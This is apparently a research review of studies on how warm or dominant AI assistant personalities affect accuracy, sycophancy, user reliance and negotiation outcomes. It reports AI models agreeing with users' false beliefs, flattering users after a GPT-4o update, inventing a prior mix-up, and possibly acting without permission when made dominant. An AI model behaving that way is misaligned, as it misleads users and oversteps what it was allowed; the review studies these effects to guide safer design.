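The researchers themselves wrote per cent instead of percentage points in their institute's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), which reported "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes". *Friendly AI chatbots may be less accurate, study says* (2026), a Mashable article republished by Creative Collaboration, has "up to 30 percent more errors". The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* correctly gives percentage points. The per cent versions understate the increase in mistakes, which averaged 60% in relative terms across the four tasks.

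### Ruling out other explanations

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran several controls. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Warm and original models also refused harmful requests at similar rates. The training evidently didn't reduce most of the models' general capability. These tests may miss the problem because their answers are letters or numbers, which can convey little tone, whereas a free-text answer can drift into reassurance.

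Reply length explains very little of the increase in errors. Warm replies averaged 734 characters and the originals 877, and each extra 100 characters went with 0.32 points fewer errors. The 143-character difference would therefore add about half a point to the error rate. After adjusting for length, the increase was still 6.99 points.

The most informative control was cold training, in which the researchers trained Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations but with concise, emotionally neutral replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. According to the preprint, GPT-4o had produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any facts lost in the warm rewriting would probably be missing from the cold replies too, yet the cold models kept their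 accuracy.

Asking for warmth in a system prompt had weaker and less consistent effects than training a model to be warm. In the preprint, a warm prompt lowered Qwen's accuracy on plain questions by 4.1 points but raised Llama 70B's by 4.4. When the user was sad and stated a false belief, accuracy fell by 10.3 points for Qwen and 3.7 for Llama. These results matter more than the training results for a system like the virtual patient's, which changes its style through instructions.

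### Did the training change more than warmth?

The controls make it unlikely that fine-tuning alone caused all the errors, but the models learned more than friendliness from the training. GPT-4o rewrote the training replies under instructions to sound like the user's closest and most supportive friend, validate feelings, reassure the user and write informally. Validating a feeling differs from endorsing a belief, but a model trained on thousands of validating replies may not learn to distinguish the two.

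Some of the warm models' answers also have faults that are hard to describe as warmth. When asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm Mistral Small apologised for an earlier mix-up that had never happened, then wrongly named John Swinney, the next leader. The model had apparently learned phrases from the middle of conversations and used them at the start of one.

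The researchers left refusals out of the scores, except on conspiracy theories, where they counted a refusal as correct. This may have enlarged the gap for the two Llama models. In the preprint, the original Llama 8B declined 708 of 14,000 medical prompts and the warm version only 56. If the extra questions that the warm version answered were unusually hard, they would raise its error rate, by up to about 5 points if it got every one wrong. Llama 70B had a similar drop in refusals. GPT-4o and Qwen rarely declined medical questions before or after training, so refusals cannot explain their losses in accuracy.

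The cold control has limits too, because its replies were direct as well as unfriendly, so the comparison mixes warmth with something closer to dominance. The researchers also did not train cold versions of Llama 8B or Mistral Small. Mistral Small lost by far the most accuracy on plain questions, and without a cold version it is hard to tell how much of that loss fine-tuning of any kind would have caused.

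Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the control that the Oxford study lacked. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters in three ways: on the original replies, on warm rewrites, and on "adaptive" rewrites that were warm only where the topic called for it. The table averages their results on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, the three factual question sets used in both studies.

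| Model | Original replies | Warm replies | Adaptive replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 | −6.0 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 | −6.3 | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −9.0 | −5.3 | −8.0 |

All the figures are changes in accuracy in percentage points. In the Llama and Qwen models, training on the unchanged replies caused most of the loss, and warmth lowered accuracy by another point or two. In the DeepSeek model, the warm version was more accurate than the one trained on the unchanged replies. Shi and colleagues attribute much of the loss to a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions. They write in the abstract that warmth is "not the root cause", but their discussion of the results concludes more cautiously that both the mismatch and the tone contributed.

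This weakens the Oxford result for small models but does not overturn it. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations and a higher learning rate, which could do more damage by itself. They tested TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple-choice questions, and the Oxford models might also have lost less accuracy in that format. Their control also cannot explain why cold training did not harm the larger Oxford models.

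They then tried a smaller training set of 4,803 examples, most of them from the training portions of the datasets used for testing. After training on this set with warm replies written by GPT-4o, Llama 8B kept its accuracy on all three factual sets. Its empathy score rose only from 3.47 to 3.61 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.28 after warm training on the ordinary conversations. It may have kept its accuracy partly because its manner had barely changed.

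With both training sets, the uniformly warm version still scored lower than the adaptive one, in all six comparisons, on a test of honesty under pressure. The test pushes models to contradict what they otherwise treat as true, for example by asking for an article claiming that the moon landing was a hoax. After training on the smaller set, for instance, Qwen3 8B was honest in 22% of cases with uniform warmth and 51% with adaptive warmth.

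The critique gives less support to the finding about sadness. Shi and colleagues added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence to 1,664 questions and tested Llama and DeepSeek before training and after training on the smaller set. On the three factual sets, the added emotion lowered the warm versions' accuracy by only about 2 points on average, close to its effect on the untrained DeepSeek. Models also became more honest under pressure when the user sounded emotional. The exception was medical reasoning, where the untrained Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering.

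### The kind of warmth matters

Shi and colleagues also compared eight system prompts. The results suggest that accuracy depends more on how the prompt asks for empathy than on how empathetic the model sounds. The friend prompt below is the one from the Oxford study. Empathy is GPT-4o's rating, from 1 to 5, of answers to mental-health questions, and accuracy is the average across TruthfulQA, MedQA and TriviaQA.

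| Prompt | GPT-4o-mini: empathy | GPT-4o-mini: accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B: empathy | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no emotional language | 3.67 | 76.9% | 3.47 | 65.2% |
| Lightly friendly | 3.91 | 77.6% | 3.75 | 66.5% |
| Accuracy first, warm where appropriate | 3.79 | 78.3% | 3.78 | 68.8% |
| Extremely compassionate | 4.73 | 75.8% | 4.69 | 63.2% |
| The user's closest friend | 4.34 | 72.0% | 4.67 | 56.6% |

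Light friendliness did not reduce accuracy. Extreme compassion lowered it by only one or two points, although that prompt made emotional connection the model's highest priority. The friend prompt produced no more empathy than the compassionate one but lowered accuracy considerably more. The closeness and informality it asks for may do more harm than the empathy. Some of GPT-4o-mini's loss may be an artefact of the TriviaQA scoring, which required an exact match, so a correct answer phrased in a chatty way could be marked wrong.

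The accuracy-first prompt is the most useful one for a developer. It instructs the model never to let warmth make it hedge a correct answer or agree with a wrong claim. With this prompt, both models sounded warmer and were slightly more accurate on these questions than with the direct prompt. But it lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on school mathematics from 91.5% to 88.6%, so the benefit does not extend to every task.

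### Newer models and company training

No published study appears to have repeated the Oxford experiment on a leading model from 2026. The closest evidence is a comparison of finished models. According to Creative Collaboration, Luke Nicholls, a doctoral student at the City University of New York, and colleagues tested how newer models respond to users with delusional beliefs. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was the warmest in long conversations and tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as one of the safest. Nicholls thinks newer training may be able to balance warmth and safety, and that the Oxford result applies to certain conditions rather than to warmth in general.

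This shows that one model can be both warm and comparatively safe. But nobody compared it with a colder version of the same model, so we don't know whether warmth made it less safe. Anthropic may simply have done more to prevent harm. Nicholls told 404 Media that Anthropic and OpenAI had put real effort into reducing such problems, and that not all developers were making time to do so.

More elaborate training does not always prevent these problems either. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o's default personality to make it "more intuitive and effective", and the model began to flatter users and endorse what they said. OpenAI described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous", as Creative Collaboration reports, and reversed the update. The episode shows that a company can release a sycophantic personality by mistake, but it is weak evidence about warmth because the update was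 not a controlled change in warmth alone.

Ibrahim and colleagues are unsure how large the effect is in real use. Messages that combine a personal disclosure, strong emotion and a factual question may be rare. But companion apps may train on more intimate conversations than the study did, and many small developers use similarly simple fine-tuning. The researchers also found early signs that warm models affirm users too readily when giving personal advice, where there is often no correct answer to check against.

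### Agreeable characters and sycophancy

In a related study, *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) varied the character that a model played. They wrote 275 short character descriptions, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and gave them to 13 small open models. Each model rated the characters' agreeableness on a questionnaire and then, in character, answered 4,950 messages in which a user stated an opinion and asked for agreement. Software classified each reply as agreeing, partly agreeing or disagreeing, mainly by looking for keywords.

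In nine of the 13 models, the more agreeable characters agreed with users more often. The correlation reached .87 in Llama 3.1 8B. Three other models had negative correlations. The strongest was −.48 in GPT-OSS 20B, but the effect was small in practice because the model's agreement rate stayed close to 40% for nearly all characters. The remaining model, Qwen3 0.6B, agreed with everything whatever character it played.

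These results compare characters only with each other. In all nine models, the average character was less sycophantic than the model without one. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 for sycophancy as a generic assistant and averaged 0.05 in character. Giving an assistant a definite character may therefore reduce sycophancy, even if an agreeable character reduces it less than a disagreeable one.

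The result is also weaker evidence about warmth than it seems, because agreeableness includes deference as well as warmth. The questionnaire's cooperation scale, for example, covers avoiding conflict. A character that scores high for avoiding conflict will disagree less, so part of the correlation is built into the measure. Separating warmth from deference would require some characters who are warm but assertive and others who are cold but deferential. The messages were also about opinions, so agreeing with them was not necessarily a factual mistake.

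### Possible causes and remedies

Ibrahim and colleagues propose two explanations for the loss of accuracy. One is that people often soften the truth to protect a relationship, so warm language in the text that models learn from tends to occur alongside white lies and avoided disagreements. Training a model on warm language may therefore also make it more likely to tell white lies and avoid disagreement. The other is that human raters, whose preferences developers use to train assistants, may reward warmth over correctness.

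Some evidence supports the second explanation. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reviews earlier work in which replies that matched a user's stated view often received higher ratings, and training on those ratings could reduce truthfulness. It also describes a comparison in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people's ratings of a reply's empathy and its sycophancy were positively correlated, even though nobody had trained the models for warmth. However, the warmth training in the Oxford study used no preference ratings, so if this explanation is right, the training must have amplified a tendency the models already had.

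An assistant can be warm without saying anything false. All four replies about quitting a job contain the same advice, and two of them are warm. One proposed remedy is to train on examples of warm disagreement, for instance from skilled therapists. In the Oxford study's example, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model agrees that it is. A better training reply might be: "I'm sorry things have been so hard lately. The Earth is round, though, and I'm happy to go through how we know." Rewriting ordinary conversations probably produces few such examples, because most users don't state a false belief.

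Another proposal is to reward warmth and accuracy together. Shi and colleagues instead centred the reward on empathy in a single run on one model, Qwen2.5 7B. They used reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own replies. A judge model included accuracy among its ratings but did not check the answers against correct ones. The training raised the model's empathy from 3.59 to 3.92, but its score on TriviaQA fell from 35% to 29% and its honesty under pressure fell from 26% to 20%. Its medical knowledge and its score on TruthfulQA did not fall.

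Adapting the tone to the task is a third option. In the smaller training set, Shi and colleagues used a direct tone for mathematics, logic and law, a firm one for correcting users, a professional one for medicine and safety, and a warm one for emotional support. Llama 8B then resisted users' opinions in 9.6% of cases instead of 3.7%, but it still gave the answer that matched the user's view nine times out of ten. With the accuracy-first prompt, it resisted in 22.8% of cases. Separating the steering vectors for warmth and sycophancy, described earlier, also only partly solved the problem. For now, a developer who makes an assistant warmer should test it on messages that express false beliefs or sadness, as well as on plain questions.

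### What warmth does to attachment and trust

A warm assistant's mistakes matter more if users also rely on it more. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues studied this in a randomised trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They steered Llama 3.1 70B to be more or less "relationship-seeking", which includes warmth but also humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and gradual self-disclosure. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five steering strengths from −1 to +1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged. Participants talked to the assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or politics.

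The table gives the difference between the relationship-seeking versions and the relationship-avoiding ones, in points on scales of 0 to 100.

| Participants' rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Reliance | +2.7 |
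| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

Reliance, the closest of these to trust, covers acting on the assistant's advice, using its information and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions. It rose only slightly with relationship-seeking, but by 8.6 points when people discussed personal matters instead of politics. People did not find the relationship-seeking versions more helpful, so they seem to have distinguished liking an assistant from finding it useful. However, Creative Collaboration reports that Nicholls suspects warmth can increase a chatbot's influence simply because people like it more.

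The relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging than the avoiding ones in the first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, while participants' attachment did not fade. Over the same month, participants became sadder at the end of conversations, and their sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the assistant more while liking it less, which they regard as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking version instead of an avoiding one.

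Participants' mood was slightly better after talking to a relationship-seeking version, but a month of use had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. The trial therefore found no evidence of the lasting benefit that makers of companion apps promise, or of general harm from relationship-seeking. It sampled the general population, so the effects on people who are already vulnerable could differ.

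Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a relationship-seeking strength of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues placed the median model released in 2025 at about 0.28 on the same scale. Making a typical 2025 assistant moderately more relationship-seeking would therefore move it towards the level at which people became most attached.

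## What changes when the assistant is more dominant?

There is much less direct evidence on dominance than on warmth. No published study appears to have made an assistant more dominant and then checked its answers for errors and sycophancy, as the Oxford experiment did for warmth. Most studies cover one part of dominance, such as an authoritative tone, strongly worded answers or hard bargaining, and a result for one part may not hold for the others.

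### The behaviours within dominance

An assistant can be dominant in at least six ways, and a developer can test each separately. The examples continue the conversation with the user who plans to quit on Friday.

| Behaviour | Example | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Stating views firmly | "Quitting on Friday is a bad plan." | Share of recommendations without softening |
| Expressing certainty | "You will definitely regret it." | Stated confidence compared with accuracy |
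| Contradicting the user | "No, most job searches take longer than a week." | Share of false claims that the assistant corrects |
| Setting the agenda | "We'll do your budget first, then your CV." | Who introduces each new topic |
| Making demands | "Send me your monthly expenses before we go on." | Number of requests to the user |
| Acting without asking | The assistant deletes the draft resignation email. | Share of actions it takes without permission |

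The virtual patient's "very high" dominance instruction combined several of these, so a study of that patient could not show which one affected users.

An assistant can also sound commanding while giving in to the user. Suppose it has advised against resigning, and the user answers, "I've thought about it, and Friday is right." If the assistant replies, "Then resign on Friday. Write the letter tonight and hand it in at nine," it is giving orders, but it has dropped its advice without learning anything new. If it replies, "It's your decision, and you know the job better than I do. I'd still wait, though, because you have no savings," it is deferential but keeps to its advice. A rater who scored only tone would call the first reply dominant, but the second would do better on a test for sycophancy.

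*AssertBench* (2025) tests whether a model sticks to its own judgement when a simulated user presents a true statement as either true or false. The accuracy of o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, rose by over 35% when the user endorsed the statement and fell by nearly 30% when the user denied it. Claude 3.5 Haiku became more accurate in both cases. Firmness could explain this, but so could a tendency to answer "true" more often whenever a user expresses an opinion, because every statement in the test is true.

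Two other papers also suggest that manner and firmness can change separately. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) gave nine models a description of the user. This made the models more emotionally attuned to the user, but the effect on their independence of judgement depended on the role they were playing. *LLM Assertiveness can be Mechanistically Decomposed into Emotional and Logical Components* (2025) divides assertiveness itself into an emotional part and a logical part inside the model.

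### An authoritative charity agent

*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of how a dominant chat style affects people. In the study, 360 people chatted for three minutes with an agent that asked for donations to a fictional wildlife charity. The agent ran on GPT-4o and had eight versions, each combining an authoritative or submissive style, an optimistic or pessimistic attitude, and emotional or rational appeals.

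The recipe for authority drew on research into how people of high and low rank speak:

| | Authoritative | Submissive |
|---|---|---|
| Manner | Confident, backed by data | Apologetic and hesitant |
| Pronouns | "We", "us" and "you", but not "I" | "I" and "me", but not "we" or "you" |
| Sentences | Statements, no questions | Frequent questions |
| Uncertainty | Few words such as "perhaps" and "might" | Many such words |

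After the chat, each participant chose how much of an imaginary €10 to keep and how much to give to the charity. The average donation did not differ significantly between the eight agents (p = .07). Authority explained only about 0.05% of the variation in donations, and its effect was no larger in combination with a particular attitude or type of appeal. Authority also did not affect how much people trusted the agent. People rated the submissive agents 0.21 points more benevolent, but this difference was borderline significant (p = .05).

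These results are weak evidence that authority has no effect, because many people did not notice it. In a separate check with 193 people, 59% identified the agent's authority correctly, compared with 89% for attitude and 74% for type of appeal. The check counted "I am not sure" as wrong. Recognition varied greatly between agents:

| Attitude and appeal | Recognised as authoritative | Recognised as submissive |
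|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, emotional | 57% | 24% |
| Optimistic, rational | 79% | 23% |
| Pessimistic, emotional | 77% | 65% |
| Pessimistic, rational | 96% | 58% |

Genç and colleagues suggest that optimism conveys confidence, which hides signs of submissiveness. If so, a developer who wants a cheerful, deferential assistant may need much stronger signs of deference than hedges and questions. Authoritative agents were also told to rely on data, and rational agents to use statistics. This overlap in the instructions may be why people recognised authority most easily when the agent was also rational.

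Counting words in 800 sample replies gave similar results. The submissive agents used "I" and "me" more, but differences in "we" and in expressions of certainty were not significant. The reported significance levels are consistent with a test that compared only eight averages, one per agent. A test that small could easily miss a real difference.

### Assertive wording and reliance

The clearest risk of a dominant style is that people will believe wrong answers because they sound certain. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that people hear plain statements without hedges as confident assertions, so an assistant can sound certain without using words like "definitely". The same review reports that human raters often prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct, so training on their ratings can make a model sound more certain than it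 should.

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimates how often this could mislead people. Participants relied on about 65% of the answers that contained expressions of strong certainty. The risk measure combines this with the model's overconfidence, roughly the share of its strongly worded answers that are wrong:

- overreliance risk = share of strongly worded answers that people rely on × share of those answers that are wrong

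GPT-4o, the most accurate model in the study, had an average risk of nearly 10%. With a reliance rate of 65%, this implies that about 15% of its strongly worded answers were wrong (0.65 × 0.15 ≈ 0.10).

Whether reliance on an assistant is a problem depends on how well its certainty matches its accuracy, which researchers call calibration. A well-calibrated assistant is right about 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure. If 95% of an assistant's firm answers are right, people who follow only 65% of them are too cautious. A dominance instruction could damage calibration by removing hedges from right and wrong answers alike, but no published study appears to have measured this.

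Assertive wording also sways language models. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) added a misleading note to questions that a model otherwise got wrong 0.9% of the time. Compared with hedged wording, assertive wording raised the error rate by 16 percentage points when the note gave only the wrong answer, and by 27 points when it also gave a false reason. When the note came after the answer options, the error rate was 6.6% for a hedged note from another participant and 49.9% for an assertive note from the session's organiser. These figures come from one model and one language. They suggest that a dominant assistant could mislead other AI systems as well as people, and that an assistant has to resist the same kind of pressure when a forceful user is wrong.

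### Dominance in negotiation

The largest set of results explicitly about dominance comes from negotiation research. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents bargained with each other over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for how much it emphasised warmth and dominance. The first version of the paper covers about 120,000 negotiations and the published version more than 180,000.

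When agents reached a deal, the more dominant ones earned more points for themselves, but the two sides created less value in total. Dominant agents hedged less and asked more direct questions. This contradicts the charity recipe, under which authoritative agents were not allowed to ask any. The kind of question probably matters, because an agent takes control by asking "What is the most you can pay?" but gives it up by asking "Would that be all right?"

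Counting only completed deals can make dominance look more profitable than it is. If a dominant agent earns 60 points per deal but closes half its negotiations, while a warmer one earns 50 points and closes 80%, the dominant agent averages 30 points per negotiation and the warmer one 40. In the first version of the paper, dominance had no significant effect on whether agents reached a deal. But Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an account of the published version, reports that aggressive agents reached an impasse more often. "Aggressive" suggests coldness as well as dominance, so both findings can be true.

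According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the prompt for an agent named "The Art of the Deal" called for ruthless tactics and dismissed fairness. Other agents kept walking away from it, so it gained little for itself. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above all, then use everything it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It did well for both itself and its counterparts. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant interaction between warmth and dominance, so there is no sign that warmth cancels the advantage of dominance.

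The scores measure how dominant the prompts were, not how dominant the agents sounded, and people who wrote dominant prompts may also have chosen other tactics that affected the results. It is also unclear how far the findings apply to human counterparts. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) lists as an open question whether dominance from an AI provokes the same reactance (the urge to resist pressure) as dominance from a person.

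An agent can also make tough demands without a commanding tone. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people, several language models and a set of statistical programs played the same trading games. The statistical programs gained the most by making aggressive proposals, although the other players often rejected them. The language models were more conservative.

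### Cooperation and self-assertion

Dominance may also make a model less cooperative, though the evidence is indirect. *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study by Mizuki Sakai and colleagues in which GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The researchers set one Big Five trait at a time to its highest or lowest level. Agreeableness had by far the largest effect on cooperation, while the other traits, including extraversion, had little effect.

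The positions of these traits on the interpersonal circle allow a rough inference about dominance:

- more extraversion = more warmth and more dominance, with little change in cooperation
- more agreeableness = more warmth and less dominance, with more cooperation

If the effects are additive, warmth increased cooperation and dominance reduced it by about the same amount. This assumes that the models interpret the traits as the circle defines them, which the steering experiments described earlier give reason to doubt. Less cooperation can be an advantage, because cooperative settings made the older models easier to exploit. The newer models were more selective, cooperating with partners who cooperated in return and treating others with caution.

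In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find one feature for each Big Five trait in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They then steered each feature down or up and tested the model's social skills. They claim that agreeableness slightly impairs tasks that require self-assertion. The table shows the model's scores, in per cent, with the feature steered down, left alone and steered up.

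| Task | Agreeableness | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 49 / 46 / 44 | Not reported |
| Decision-making | 49 / 47 / 42 | 54 / 47 / 46 |
| Goal regulation | 41 / 39 / 35 | 45 / 39 / 29 |
| Organisational skill | 64 / 55 / 45 | 36 / 55 / 64 |
| Rule-following | Not reported | 61 / 56 / 51 |

The leadership scores match 19, 18 and 17 correct answers out of 39, so each step is a difference of one answer. Raising either agreeableness or extraversion lowered the scores for decision-making and goal regulation. Both traits involve warmth, so warmth may explain these losses better than deference does. Only organisational skill rose with extraversion and fell with agreeableness, as one would expect if dominance helped, but its scores are consistent with a test of only 11 questions.

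Rule-following fell as extraversion rose, but the tasks gave the model no actions to take, so this is only weak evidence that a more dominant model would act without permission more often. The autonomy vector mentioned earlier is stronger evidence, because it made a model consult the user far less often. A developer who wants a firm tone should therefore keep the rules on permission separate from the tone, for example by having the software require confirmation before the assistant deletes a file or sends an email.

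### How people react to dominant machines

People recognised dominance in computers long before language models. In a 1995 experiment by Clifford Nass and colleagues, 48 people with dominant or submissive personalities worked with a computer whose style was either dominant or submissive. The dominant computer used assertions and expressed high confidence, while the submissive one used questions and suggestions and expressed less confidence. People preferred the computer whose style matched their own personality.

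This result conflicts with complementarity, which predicts that dominant people would get on better with a submissive computer. Complementarity may describe how people behave in the moment rather than whom they like, since people can yield to a dominant partner without liking them. The experiment also varied confidence together with dominance, so a preference for the dominant computer could partly be a preference for clear answers. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that users of an ordinary assistant would like the virtual patient's rule of mirroring dominance.

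An assistant's apparent gender may also affect how people react. In *Virtual Backlash* (Wessler, Schneeberger and colleagues, 2022), 223 people watched a video of an animated career coach called Luca, who was either male or female and used either large, dominant gestures or small, neutral ones. Luca said the same words in every version. The table gives average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Coach | Liking, neutral | Liking, dominant | Competence, neutral | Competence, dominant |
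|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 4.03 | 4.40 | 4.22 | 4.80 |
| Female | 4.21 | 3.60 | 4.42 | 4.35 |

Dominant gestures made people like the female coach less and rate the male coach as more competent. They did not significantly change how much people overall would pay for either coach. The study used only one character of each gender, so clothing, hair or how natural the gestures looked could have contributed to the difference between the coaches. Its dominance scale also included whether the coach seemed arrogant, so it partly measured coldness.

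The result matters most for assistants with a face or a gendered voice. An earlier negotiation experiment that Wessler and colleagues describe is more relevant to text assistants, because it varied the agents' words and offers but kept their gestures the same. People found assertive agents less friendly and more arrogant, whether the agent was male or female.

### Would a more dominant assistant be less sycophantic?

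An assistant with a firmer manner would plausibly give in to users less often. Most of the models that Shah and colleagues tested were more sycophantic when playing agreeable characters, but the characters' warmth could explain this just as well as their deference. The link may not appear when models are not assigned characters. *The Personality Illusion* found little or no link between models' self-reported agreeableness and their sycophancy.

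The effect of more dominance should also depend on why a model gives in to the user. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes giving in to avoid conflict from giving in because the model is unsure and assumes the user knows more. More dominance could usefully reduce the first kind, but reducing the second could do harm, since an assistant that is unsure of a medical fact should reconsider when a doctor corrects it.

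The possible benefit therefore has to be weighed against two risks: the assistant may defend its own mistakes, and users may believe them more readily. One experiment could measure all of this:

1. Create three versions of an assistant with equal warmth. One is deferential, one takes the lead but expresses only as much certainty as its accuracy justifies, and one takes the lead and always sounds certain. Have readers confirm the differences.
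2. Give each version problems with known answers, such as the solver-checked logic puzzles in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026). Have users object, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. Count how often the assistant abandons a correct answer and how often it keeps a wrong one.
3. Let people decide on a final answer after reading the replies. To isolate the effect of wording, also show some people right and wrong answers with a randomly chosen tone. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) did this with hedged, neutral and confident explanations, and checked that the changes in tone did not affect length.

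The main result would be the share of people who end up with the right answer. The invented figures below show why counting only sycophantic replies would not be enough.

| | Deferential | Dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's final answer is right when the user starts out wrong | 60% | 75% |
| Assistant's final answer is wrong when the user starts out right | 10% | 20% |
| Users who follow the assistant | 60% | 80% |
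| Wrong users who are corrected | 0.60 × 0.60 = 36% | 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% |
| Right users who are misled | 0.10 × 0.60 = 6% | 0.20 × 0.80 = 16% |

Here the dominant assistant corrects 24 more of every 100 users who start out wrong, but misleads 10 more of every 100 who start out right. It does better overall only if more than about 29% of users start out wrong (10 ÷ (24 + 10)). It could therefore help people who hold common misconceptions and harm experts who use it to check their work.

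Comparing the two dominant versions would show whether the harm comes from taking the lead or from sounding too certain. If the version that sounded certain only when justified corrected as many users as the other and misled fewer, a developer could let an assistant set the agenda and contradict users while still requiring it to say when it is unsure.
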